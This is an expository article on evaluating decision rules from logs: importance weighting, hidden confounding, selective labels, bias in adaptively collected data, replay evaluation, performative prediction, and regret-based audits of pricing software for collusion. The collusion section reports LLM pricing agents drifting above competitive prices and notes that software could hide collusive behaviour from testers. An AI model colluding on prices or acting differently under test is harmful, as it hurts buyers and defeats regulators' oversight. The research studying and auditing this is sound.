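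*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) instead uses a model in which similar options share parameters. When a system has thousands of options, such a model can predict results for those that the log barely covers. This assumes that the options treated as similar really are.

### When one result follows many decisions

For an agent or a long course of treatment, a single outcome may follow dozens of decisions. The weight of the whole sequence is then the product of the weights of its steps:

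w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_log(aₜ | hₜ)

Suppose the logging rule tosses a fair coin at each step, and the new rule picks one of the two actions 72% of the time. Each step has a weight of about 1.45 or 0.55. These weights average 1, and their squares average 1.2. The average squared weight of a fifty-step sequence is therefore 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, so a thousand logged sequences would hold roughly as much information as a tenth of one sequence run under the new rule.

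This problem is visible in the weights. A typical sequence in the example has a weight of about 0.004, although the average over all possible sequences is 1. In a real log, the average weight will usually be well below 1, and a few sequences will account for most of the total weight.

Differences between language models are far larger. Liu and colleagues compared the probability of a whole run under the model being evaluated with its probability under the model that produced the log. In their household-chores game, these probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁵ (e³⁵). Self-normalising didn't help, because one run received almost all the weight.

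Their alternative is to train a model on the logged runs to predict what an agent will see after each action, then let the new agent act in this simulated environment and average its predicted scores. They tested this on four tasks: answering questions, science exercises, household chores and shopping. For most of the tests, they took a published agent that had not produced the logs and made five versions of it, replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then compared the versions' estimated ranking with their ranking in the real task, using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

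| Method | Mean over six tests | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation (predicts future reward at each step) | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Prediction model alone | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Inverse-probability weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The simulation was clearly the most consistent method, but five of the six tests ranked only five versions. In one of those five, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The remaining test ranked ten versions of two agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00. No baseline scored above 0.13 in that test. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the self-normalised method's high scores to ties caused by numerical rounding.

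Telling a competent agent from one that acts at random half the time is also easier than comparing two competent agents. The tests measured rankings, so they don't show that the method could check a requirement such as "completes at least 65% of tasks". Without randomness in the logs, the estimates depend on the simulation's predictions holding in situations the logs rarely contain. The Replay Gap experiment found that new agents get into such situations quickly.

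### When people choose for unrecorded reasons

Suppose receptionists, rather than software, choose the messages, and they send B to the 10% of patients who seem most forgetful. Only half of those patients attend, although 70% of all patients would attend if they were sent B. An analyst who sees B in 10% of records might assign it an action probability of 0.1 and estimate that 50% of patients would attend under "always B".

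Statisticians call this hidden confounding, because an unrecorded cause affects both the action and the outcome. Here the weights average 1 and the effective sample size is 100, as they would be if a computer had chosen at random, and the analyst cannot detect the problem from the log. If the receptionists had recorded how forgetful each patient seemed, the analyst could compare patients who seemed equally forgetful but got different messages, provided that some patients at each level of forgetfulness got each message.

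Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured the effect in a simulation of debt collection. Each simulated portfolio had a million loans, and a collector could do nothing, send a text or app message, phone, or visit, with or without a discount. Hidden traits, such as how hard a borrower found it to pay, affected both repayment and the collector's choice. Under one of the rules they evaluated, the collector visited every borrower in arrears and offered a 27.5% discount. Because this was a simulation, they could also run that rule and compare the estimates with its actual score.

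When the hidden traits didn't affect the collector's choices, the doubly robust estimate was off by about $1 to $4 per decision, well within the range expected from chance. When they did, it was about $57 below the true value of about $270. A more flexible model with 15 recorded attributes of each loan and borrower had almost the same error. In a separate set of runs, stronger hidden traits raised the error to $121, or 44% of the true value. Estimates for a rule that sent everyone a text message stayed close to the true value throughout, so the error depends on the rule being evaluated as well as the log.

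Agreement between methods did not show that their estimates were accurate. Five of the simpler estimates for the visiting rule were badly wrong, yet they came within 30 cents of one another because their formulas reduce to nearly the same calculation with those models. The more flexible methods disagreed by $18 to $29 on average, but they disagreed even without hidden confounding.

Real randomisation did work. In most runs, the simulated collector made 8% of decisions at random and flagged them. Estimates from these decisions alone showed no clear error, however strong the hidden traits were, but their intervals were about three times as wide. A portfolio had about 59,000 random decisions spread over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so fewer than 1,500 matched any one rule. Prado and colleagues did not fit the simulation to a real lender, so the dollar figures show only that errors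 of this size are possible.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In lending, the decision also determines whether the outcome is observed, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, discuss the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. Checking an algorithm was easy where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the company had repayment records for the loans the algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that only the algorithm would have approved.

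This combines missing support with hidden confounding, since officers approve some applicants for reasons they don't write down. Suppose an algorithm would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. Officers approved 500 of those 600, and 40 of them defaulted. The other 100 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the algorithm's default rate is between 6.7% and 23.3%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and the algorithm refuses the 20 of those 90 that it considers riskiest. The bank knows what happened to all the remaining 70, of whom 5 defaulted. If a stricter officer approved 70 of 100 similar applicants and 8 defaulted, the algorithm did better at the same approval rate. Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges at equal release rates in a 2018 study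 of bail.

Instead of relying on the bank to randomise, the method assumes that chance decides which officer sees which applicant. Even if that holds, the method can't evaluate an algorithm more lenient than the most lenient officer. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, nobody learns whether such people would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating the experts' shared decision as correct in such cases, when there is reason to think that it reflects expertise. If it reflects a shared prejudice, this would build the prejudice into the evaluation.

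D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range of possible outcomes without assuming anything about why officers approve or reject applicants. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants to officers who use either strict or looser guidelines, and the algorithm would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants. Under the strict guidelines, officers approve 450 of those 600, of whom 430 repay and 20 default. Under the looser ones, they approve 480, of whom 420 repay and 60 default. Combining the two groups shows that at least 430 of the 600 would repay and at least 60 would default, which leaves 110 unknown. The strict group alone would leave 150 unknown, and the looser group alone would leave 120.

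### How much to randomise

An organisation that controls its logging rule can avoid most of these problems by randomising enough. To estimate B's success rate with a standard error of 0.02, the clinic needs about 525 results for B (0.7 × 0.3/0.02²). That takes 1,050 patients if the clinic sends B to half of them, 5,250 if it sends B to 10%, and 52,500 if it sends B to 1%.

If B were 10 percentage points worse than A, those 525 patients would miss about 50 extra appointments at any of the three rates. Here B is 10 points better, so the patients who get A in the meantime miss about 50 extra appointments at a rate of 50%, about 470 at 10% and about 5,200 at 1%. A low rate is therefore cautious only when the new action might do serious harm, because it gives staff time to notice the harm and stop.

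When there are many actions, the probability of each one matters more than their total. Prado and colleagues split 8% across 44 combinations, so each had a probability of less than 0.2%.

Douglas and colleagues work out the best logging probabilities for the inverse-probability estimate, depending on what the designer knows. With no information about the new rule or the outcomes, equal probabilities give the smallest worst-case error. If the designer knows both the new rule and the success rates μ, the best logging rule is:

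π_log(a | x) ∝ π_new(a | x) × √μ(a, x)

Suppose two recommendations succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the new rule picks the better one with probability 0.1. The best logging rule picks it with probability 0.25. The resulting estimate has about a quarter less variance than a direct trial of the new rule with the same number of users, and more users get a recommendation they like. If there are several possible new rules, the designer replaces π_new with its root mean square across those rules. A clinic equally likely to need an estimate for "always A" or "always B" should assign B about 52% of the time.

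The square root of μ applies only to the inverse-probability estimate. For a doubly robust estimate with accurate predictions, the spread of outcomes replaces it. Success rates of 90% and 10% have equal spreads, so the best logging rule in that example would then be the new rule itself.

In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a rule that chose with equal probability among the ten best. When the logging rule chose with equal probability among the ten with the highest estimated success rates, 1,000 records gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from uniform randomisation. Such a large gain depends on good advance estimates. A narrow logging rule also gives some actions no chance of being chosen, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the log grows.

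Sometimes an analyst can't change any logging rule but can pay for more records from existing ones. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, propose buying each record from the source that, per unit of cost, most reduces the largest variance among the estimates for the rules under evaluation. Only the combined log needs support, so one branch of a clinic could send only A and another only B, as long as their patients were alike and responded in the same way.

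Combining logs also changes the weights. Suppose one branch sends B with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.5, and each supplies 500 records. Using each branch's own probability gives B records a weight of 50 in the first branch and 2 in the second. Using the combined probability of 0.26 gives them all a weight of 3.8, which reduces the standard error of a doubly robust estimate with accurate predictions from 0.074 to 0.028. In simulations and a test based on data from an AIDS drug trial, Biswas and Zhu's method beat standard ways of dividing a budget between sources, and its estimates remained accurate when the buying stopped early.

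## Logs from a system that was learning as it ran

The estimates so far assume a fixed rule for choosing messages, but Thompson sampling changes the clinic's rule after every patient. In the resulting log, a message's recorded success rate tends to be too low, even if every line is accurate.

Three patients are enough to show why. Suppose messages A and B each work half the time. The first patient gets A, the second gets B, and the third gets whichever did better, with a coin toss to settle ties. The first two results can come out in four equally likely ways:

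| Patient 1 (gets A) | Patient 2 (gets B) | Patient 3 gets | A's success rate in the log, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| attended | attended | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| attended | missed | A | 0.75 |
| missed | attended | B | 0 |
| missed | missed | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

In the second row, A has one success and then a patient who attends half the time, so its rate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. In the first row, A's rate stays at 1 if B wins the toss and averages 0.75 if A wins it. The mean of the four rows is 0.4375, below the true rate of 0.5, and B's mean is the same by symmetry.

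After a good start, the system sends A to more patients, and their results bring its rate back towards 0.5. After a bad start, it often stops sending A, so the low rate is never corrected. Among the pooled patients from thousands of such trials, half of those sent A would have attended. The shortfall appears when the rate is calculated separately for each log, because the logs with the least data on A tend to be the ones where A did badly.

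Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens whenever a system favours options that have done well so far, though with three or more options the proof needs a further technical condition. The bias disappears only if the amount of data on an option doesn't depend on that option's results. Under the three-patient procedure, the clinic's real rates of 60% and 70% would appear on average as 54% and just under 65%.

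In their simulations, the bias faded for the option that a good learning algorithm settled on but could persist for the options it abandoned. This matters for a regret clause because if the log understates how well the abandoned options worked, the system's regret looks smaller than it was.

### Unbiased estimates with the wrong shape

Weighting by action probabilities removes the bias, provided that every option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose patient 3 gets the leading message with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. To estimate A's success rate, average patient 1's result with a score for patient 3. If patient 3 got A, the score is their result divided by the probability of A. If patient 3 got B, the score is 0.

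If A failed and B succeeded, patient 3 gets A and attends with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and that success counts as 10, so the expected score is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the other three cases, so bad luck at the start no longer distorts the average. But the individual estimates are very inaccurate. After A fails and B succeeds, A's estimated success rate is 0% nineteen times out of twenty and 500% the other time.

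A longer log makes the errors smaller but does not correct the shape of their distribution. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good treatments. The trial assigns them evenly in the first half, then gives whichever looks better to 90% of people in the second. If the clinic did this with 1,000 patients and two messages that each work half the time, a doubly robust estimate of message A's success rate would have a standard error of about 0.020 if A did better in the first half and 0.039 if it did worse.

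Since the messages are equally good, chance decides which one wins, however many patients there are. The estimates therefore come from a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a single bell curve, or normal distribution. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, the mixture was still plainly not normal with a million people in each trial.

The usual measure of an interval's reliability is its coverage, the share of repeated logs in which it contains the true value. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, ran Thompson sampling 5,000 times on simulated data in which neither action was better. Ordinary 90% confidence regions contained the true values much less than 90% of the time, and longer logs did not help. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*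 (2025) reports the same failure after 10,000 rounds for several algorithms designed to keep regret as low as possible.

### Adaptive weights

Hadad and colleagues' remedy is to give less influence to rounds in which the action was unlikely. Let Γₜ be the doubly robust score for round t, and let pₜ be the probability that the system gave the action in question at that moment. The simplest version of their estimate is:

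V̂ = Σ √pₜ Γₜ / Σ √pₜ

Dividing by pₜ inside the score and then multiplying by √pₜ leaves a weight of 1/√pₜ on the outcome. This is a compromise between the plain average and full inverse-probability weighting:

| Probability of the action | Plain average | Inverse-probability weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.16 |

The square root works because a score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/pₜ. Multiplying the score by √pₜ multiplies its variance by pₜ, which cancels the 1/pₜ. Every round then contributes the same variance to the sum whatever happened earlier, and the error in the sum approaches a normal distribution. In the 1,000-patient trial, the standard error is 0.019 if A won the first half and 0.031 if it lost, and the auditor can calculate the right one from the log.

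In simulations with three actions, Hadad and colleagues' intervals had roughly the right coverage, even when the worst action had only about 50 records out of 100,000. The method needs the recorded probabilities, and they must not shrink too fast. In the simulations, no action's probability fell below t^(−0.7)/3, which is about 1 in 9,500 at round 100,000.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy extend the same square-root weights to regression models, which could estimate how a message's effect varies with a patient's age. Their weighted confidence regions had reliable coverage in the simulations where the ordinary ones failed. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports coverage for a related weighted method, from 2,500 simulated runs. For learning rules that changed their probabilities smoothly and kept them away from zero, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93%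 to 95% of the time in all five test environments. For a rule that explored less and less, coverage was slightly too low in two of the five.

When a system updates in batches, an analyst can use a simpler method. If the clinic updated its software once a week, the rule would be fixed within each week, so an analyst could compare A with B separately for each week and then combine the results. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, found that this controlled false alarms better than adaptive weights in logs of up to about 300 records. From about 500 records, adaptive weights also controlled false alarms and were slightly better at detecting real differences. The weekly method also works if attendance falls for everyone in winter, as long as the gap in attendance between the two messages stays the same.

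The clinic could also choose a learning method whose logs are easier to analyse. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) widens the distributions the algorithm samples from, so that it explores more. In simulations, ordinary confidence intervals then had the right coverage, but regret was somewhat higher. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for two modified versions. For the clinic, higher regret means that a few more patients get the worse message so that an auditor can measure both.

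### Intervals that are valid at any stopping time

Another remedy doesn't need action probabilities. It uses only the results of patients who got message B, in order. These results are like successive tosses of the same coin, and the system's learning affects only how many of them the log contains. An interval that is valid for every number of results at once is therefore valid for whatever number the system produced. It also stays valid if the auditor checks the log every day and stops when they like.

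One simple construction allows an error probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)) after n patients, which adds up to 0.05 over all n. With Hoeffding's inequality, this gives an interval of plus or minus 25 percentage points after 100 patients, compared with 9 for an ordinary interval. Better constructions give narrower intervals, but Hadad and colleagues found that this type of interval was still often wide in their simulations. Such intervals suit systems that never randomise, or logs with missing probabilities.

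Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, avoid some of that width by simulating the system that produced the log. For each possible success rate of B, they simulate many runs of the system and keep that rate if B's average in the real log would not be unusual among those runs. The simulation also needs success rates for the other messages. Using the estimated rates gave error rates up to 12% larger than intended in one test, so the method deliberately sets the other messages' rates slightly too high. Its intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method, with the largest gains for actions that the system rarely chose.

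### When an analyst can ignore the learning

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, identify cases where the problem "washes away". Suppose a system chooses between two equally good messages, A and B, by coin toss for the first 50 of 10,000 patients, then sends whichever is ahead with probability 0.9. The results that determined which message was ahead are a tiny part of the log, so the plain average of A's results is approximately normally distributed and an ordinary interval works. If the coin tosses last for 5,000 patients, those results make up half the log and an ordinary interval doesn't work.

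Inverse-probability weighting fails in both cases because the weights for the last 9,950 patients still depend on the results from the first 50. An analyst who weights the records as a precaution can therefore make an acceptable estimate worse.

The learning also matters less once one action is clearly better and the system has settled on it, but it is hard to know when that has happened. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved that, for common algorithms with a minimum probability for each action, ordinary estimates of the difference between two actions become normally distributed when there is a real difference but not when there is none. However large the batches are, the estimates are still not close to normal for some small differences. The Australian vaccination trial never found a clear winner, so it would be unwise to analyse a log like that as if its probabilities had settled.

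### Evaluating a procedure that learns

An auditor may want to evaluate a new learning procedure before anyone uses it. The weighted estimates above are for single actions or fixed rules, but a learning procedure's later choices depend on results it has not yet seen. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, solve this by throwing records away. Their method needs a log in which the system chose every action with equal probability:

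1. Start the new procedure with an empty history.
2. Give it the input from the next record, and let it choose an action.
3. If its choice matches the logged action, reveal the outcome, count it, and add the record to the procedure's history.
4. If its choice doesn't match, discard the record and leave the history unchanged.
5. Repeat to the end of the log, then average the outcomes that counted.

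Here is the method applied to the procedure that tries each message once and then follows the better record:

| Record | Logged message | Result | Procedure's choice | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | attended | A | yes |
| 2 | A | missed | B | no |
| 3 | B | missed | B | yes |
| 4 | B | attended | A | no |
| 5 | A | attended | A | yes |

Two of the three kept patients attended, so the estimate is 67%. The procedure has also got stuck on message A, as it could in real use, and it never learns that message B worked for patient 4.

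With two actions, each record has a 50% chance of matching, so 1,000 records yield about 500 usable steps. With 20 actions, the yield falls to about 50. If the log came from a rule that sent A 90% of the time, the analyst could keep every match on B and a random one in nine of the matches on A, leaving about 100 steps.

The method works because a match depends only on the logged random choice, so the kept patients are a fair sample. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that every possible history of a given length is as likely in the replay as in live use, if the log is long enough to supply it. They assume that patients are independent draws from one unchanging population, which rules out a procedure's choices affecting later patients. (With a log of fixed length, the number of usable steps varies, which can introduce a small bias.)

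The replay also covers only the early part of the procedure's run. A log of 1,000 patients shows how it performs over its first 500, when it is still making most of its mistakes. In addition, the score from a single replay can be far from the procedure's average. Li, Chu and colleagues give the example of a procedure that uses the first input, which is as random as a coin toss, to decide whether to take the good action forever or the bad one forever. Its average score is 0.5, but every replay gives 0 or 1, however long the log. To see the spread as well as the average, an auditor can replay the procedure on several separate stretches of the log.

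They checked the method on Yahoo's front page, where three learning algorithms each chose news stories for a group of live visitors and a fourth group saw random stories. Editors sometimes forced a story on to the page and the log did not record it, so the replayed click rates did not match the live ones exactly. But each algorithm's ratio of replayed to live click rate rose and fell with the others', over 16 days in one comparison and 18 in another. This is good evidence that the method can rank learning algorithms, and weaker evidence that it measures their absolute performance accurately.

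Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, use a simulator instead. They estimate each action's success rate from the log, run the learning procedure thousands of times with those rates, and widen the interval to allow for errors in the estimates. This method uses all the records and can project beyond the period the log covers. In their tests, which included data from a trial of payments for answering phone surveys in Uganda, the 90% intervals had reliable coverage, while intervals from standard methods often had coverage well below 90%. So far, the method handles only systems that ignore their inputs, as the clinic's does.

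### When decisions change the people

All these methods assume that patients respond to a given message in the same way whichever rule is in use. Predictions can break this assumption by changing the outcomes they predict. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as performative prediction.

Suppose the clinic predicts each patient's risk of missing an appointment, and staff make more effort to phone patients with higher predicted risks. Without calls, 40% would miss, and the calls reduce that share to 0.40 − 0.5 × (predicted risk). If the software predicts 40%, staff phone often and 20% miss. If the clinic retrains the software on those results, it predicts 20%, so staff phone less and 30% miss. Further retraining gives predictions of 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions eventually settle at about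 26.7%.

At that point the prediction matches the outcomes it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Stopping there isn't necessarily desirable, since fewer patients missed their appointments when the software wrongly predicted 40%. Stability also doesn't guarantee the smallest errors. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the frequencies it brings about and still have the largest possible average error on those outcomes.

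An old log can mislead an auditor. Suppose an auditor tests a new model, which predicts 20%, on records from the period when the old model predicted 40%. In those records 20% of patients missed, so the new model looks perfectly accurate, but 30% would miss once it was in use.

The old log is still sound evidence about the past. It can show whether the old rule sent messages to anyone who had opted out, whether it used the announced probabilities, and how many patients attended while it was in force. It can sometimes support a forecast too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction for that person. If the clinic had shown staff randomly varied predictions of 20%, 30% and 40% for similar patients, its log would show that 30%, 25% and 20% of them, respectively, missed their appointments,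 and the auditor could work out how the new model would affect attendance. If similar patients all had the same prediction, the log contains no evidence of how a different prediction would affect them.

Even varied predictions don't reveal effects that spread between people or build up over time, such as patients learning that they can ignore the text because someone will phone. To measure those effects, the clinic has to use the new rule in some branches, preferably chosen at random, and keep the old rule in the rest for comparison.

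## Testing pricing algorithms for collusion from their logs

When competing sellers set prices with learning software, each seller's prices affect the data the other's software learns from. If one shop cuts its price, the second shop sells less and its software changes its own price in response. The first shop's software then learns from that response. Two such systems can end up charging more than they would under normal competition, without being programmed to do so and without communicating. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

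The best-known example is a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which two sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the sellers typically captured about 70% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly. Language models can behave similarly. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran pairs of pricing agents on DeepSeek-V3.1 with one of two instructions. When the instruction stressed not undermining profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when it mentioned that a lower price can sell more. Few runs came near monopoly prices, and the effect was weaker than in an earlier study of GPT-4.

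American courts generally want evidence of an agreement before they find illegal price-fixing, so high prices may be legal if software learned to set them by itself. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require sellers to keep passing a statistical test on the logs of their pricing software. This is the most fully developed audit of adaptive systems from logs.

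### Why audit the log and not the software

The legal economist Joseph Harrington suggested banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, and checking for those properties by reading source code or running the software on test inputs. Hartline and colleagues consider both methods insufficient. Reading code takes experts a long time and could expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave. Hartline also points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) that nobody would find an intention to collude in the Q-learning sellers' code, because the sellers learned their strategy from data.

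Testing a pricing system on chosen inputs can miss collusion. The system may respond to many factors, such as stock levels, the season and rivals' prices, so testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the inputs in real use may look quite different. A seller could also hide the inputs that lead to collusion. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

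A log avoids these difficulties because it records what the software did in the real market.

### Calibrated regret

The audit needs a definition of competitive behaviour that one seller can meet whatever its rivals do. Hartline and colleagues require each seller to charge roughly the most profitable price given the demand it faces, which depends partly on its rivals' prices. Let x_t(p) be the demand for the seller's product in round t at price p, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be its cost per unit. Its profit is u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p). Calibrated regret is the average extra profit the seller could have made by replacing each price, wherever it used it, with another:

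R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here σ is a list of replacements, such as "charge 0.60 instead of 0.66, and leave 0.30 alone".

The comparison deliberately holds rivals' prices in each round fixed, ignoring that a rival might have answered a price cut by cutting its own price. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation gives up profit in the current round, and the formula counts that loss as regret. Nisan and Zerah attribute the Q-learning sellers' collusion to this kind of foresight, since Q-learning values future as well as current profits.

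Regret against the best single price is too weak a measure for detecting collusion. Hartline and colleagues show this with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both are priced above their value. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55.

Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its average profit per buyer works out as follows:

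| Seller 1's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest (what it did) | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned more, so seller 1 has no regret by the weaker measure. The extra profit from recognising low-value buyers hides what it loses by overcharging the others. But if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have made 0.013 more per buyer, so its calibrated regret is positive. (Replacing 0.66 with 0.52 would have added 0.019, which is the full calibrated regret.)

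The problem can arise even without private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that in some markets one seller can steer a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, yet neither has much regret against the best single price. Nisan and Zerah study a version of Calvano and colleagues' market in which every buyer has to buy from one of the two sellers. They prove that sellers with low regret against the best single price can sustain prices as high as they like, whereas two sellers who both minimise calibrated regret end up close to the competitive price in almost every round. Low regret against the best single price doesn't by itself cause collusion, though. When Nisan and Zerah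 ran two standard algorithms with only that guarantee, prices fell to the competitive level.

A regulator would have to audit every seller, because a rival can manipulate even an algorithm with low calibrated regret into charging high prices. The rival will then have high calibrated regret and fail its audit.

### Prices that move together

A test based on calibrated regret allows sellers' prices to rise and fall together when each seller has its own reason to change them. For example, hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each would do so even if it ignored the others' profits.

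Recent laws in California and New York, and federal proposals, try to suppress the exchange of information between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise these measures in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They study algorithms that have no calibrated regret and so make full use of what their own history reveals. When such an algorithm plays against a broad class of opponents, in some games the players' behaviour becomes correlated and at least one player profits from the correlation. They conclude that banning all valuable information between algorithms would also prohibit learning to compete.

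The theorem shows that such games exist, but not that every market is one. Other researchers have proved that in some standard pricing games, learning algorithms settle on a competitive outcome in which no seller gains from such correlation. The theorem is therefore a good objection to a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that a narrower law, such as one against pooling rivals' confidential data, would harm competition.

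### The test, step by step

Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 meets one possible buyer in each of 1,000 rounds. Each time, its software charges 0.60 with probability 0.8 and 0.50 with probability 0.2. It charges 0.60 in 800 rounds and makes 240 sales, and charges 0.50 in 200 rounds and makes 90 sales. The audit would go as follows:

1. **Estimate demand at the prices not charged.** The auditor uses inverse-probability weighting, dividing each sale by the probability of the price that produced it. Demand at 0.60 is 240/0.8/1,000 = 0.30, and demand at 0.50 is 90/0.2/1,000 = 0.45.
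2. **Compute the regret.** For each price, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, then adds up the gains. A price of 0.60 earns 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 per round, and 0.50 earns 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. Replacing 0.60 with 0.50 would gain 0.03 in 80% of rounds, or 0.024 on average. Replacing 0.50 with 0.60 would gain nothing, so the estimated regret is 0.024.
3. **Minimise over plausible costs.** The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In this example the regret is 0.036 − 0.12c for costs up to 0.3. If the cost could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, the auditor uses 0.2 and gets a regret of 0.012.
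4. **Add an error margin.** The margin δ depends on the number of rounds and on how rarely the seller used its rarest price.
5. **Compare the total with the threshold.** For a target regret of r, the seller passes if the estimate plus the margin is at most 2r.

The margin is:

δ = (k × p_max/T) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) × Σ (1/π_t + 1)²)

Here k is the number of prices, p_max is the highest price, π_t is the smallest non-zero probability the seller gave any price in round t, and α is the permitted error rate. With α at 0.05, the margin in the example is 0.73. If r is 0.05, the seller fails because there is too little data, no matter how competitive it is. The margin would fall to 0.03 after about 585,000 rounds.

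The margin puts the burden of proof on the seller, because a seller whose log contains too little information fails. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee doesn't cover sellers whose regret is between r and 2r.

### Pessimistic regret for prices never tried

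The 2024 version of the test required the seller to give every price a positive probability in every round. Software that doesn't do this can be adapted to charge a uniformly random price in a small share of rounds. If each of k prices gets a probability of at least π this way, the random rounds add at most kπ to the seller's regret when the highest price is 1. For ten prices with a probability of 1% each, that is up to 0.10, which could make a competitive seller fail a threshold of 0.05. More random pricing makes the estimates more precise but also increases the regret that the auditor is estimating.

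Many sellers also avoid certain prices for harmless reasons. For example, a seller may always charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version therefore drops the requirement and uses pessimistic regret, which is the highest regret compatible with the log. The auditor assumes that raising a price never increases demand, and gives each untried price the same demand as the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

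In the 1,000-round example, suppose that 0.80 is also on the list of possible prices. The auditor assumes that 30% of buyers would have paid it, as they did at 0.60. At a cost of 0.1, a price of 0.80 would then earn 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 per round, and the regret rises from 0.024 to 0.054. If only 10% would have paid 0.80, the regret rose only because the auditor has no data on that price, and the seller can fix this by occasionally charging 0.80. For the seller who avoids 3.00, the assumption barely raises the regret, since 3.00 would earn only 0.01 more per sale.

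Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail non-competitive logs. If a seller never tries a price, the log is the same whether demand at that price is high or low, so no calculation from the log can show whether the seller was right to avoid it. They also show that when the probabilities weren't logged, an auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over a short period, provided that the software changes its probabilities slowly, which nobody yet has a way to test.

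### How many rounds the audit needs

The guarantee holds once the number of rounds T satisfies:

T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With three prices, each used at least 10% of the time, a highest price of 1, a threshold of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the calculation gives 2 × 5.89 × 60² × 11², or about 5.1 million rounds. With ten prices, each used at least 1% of the time, it gives about 6.8 billion.

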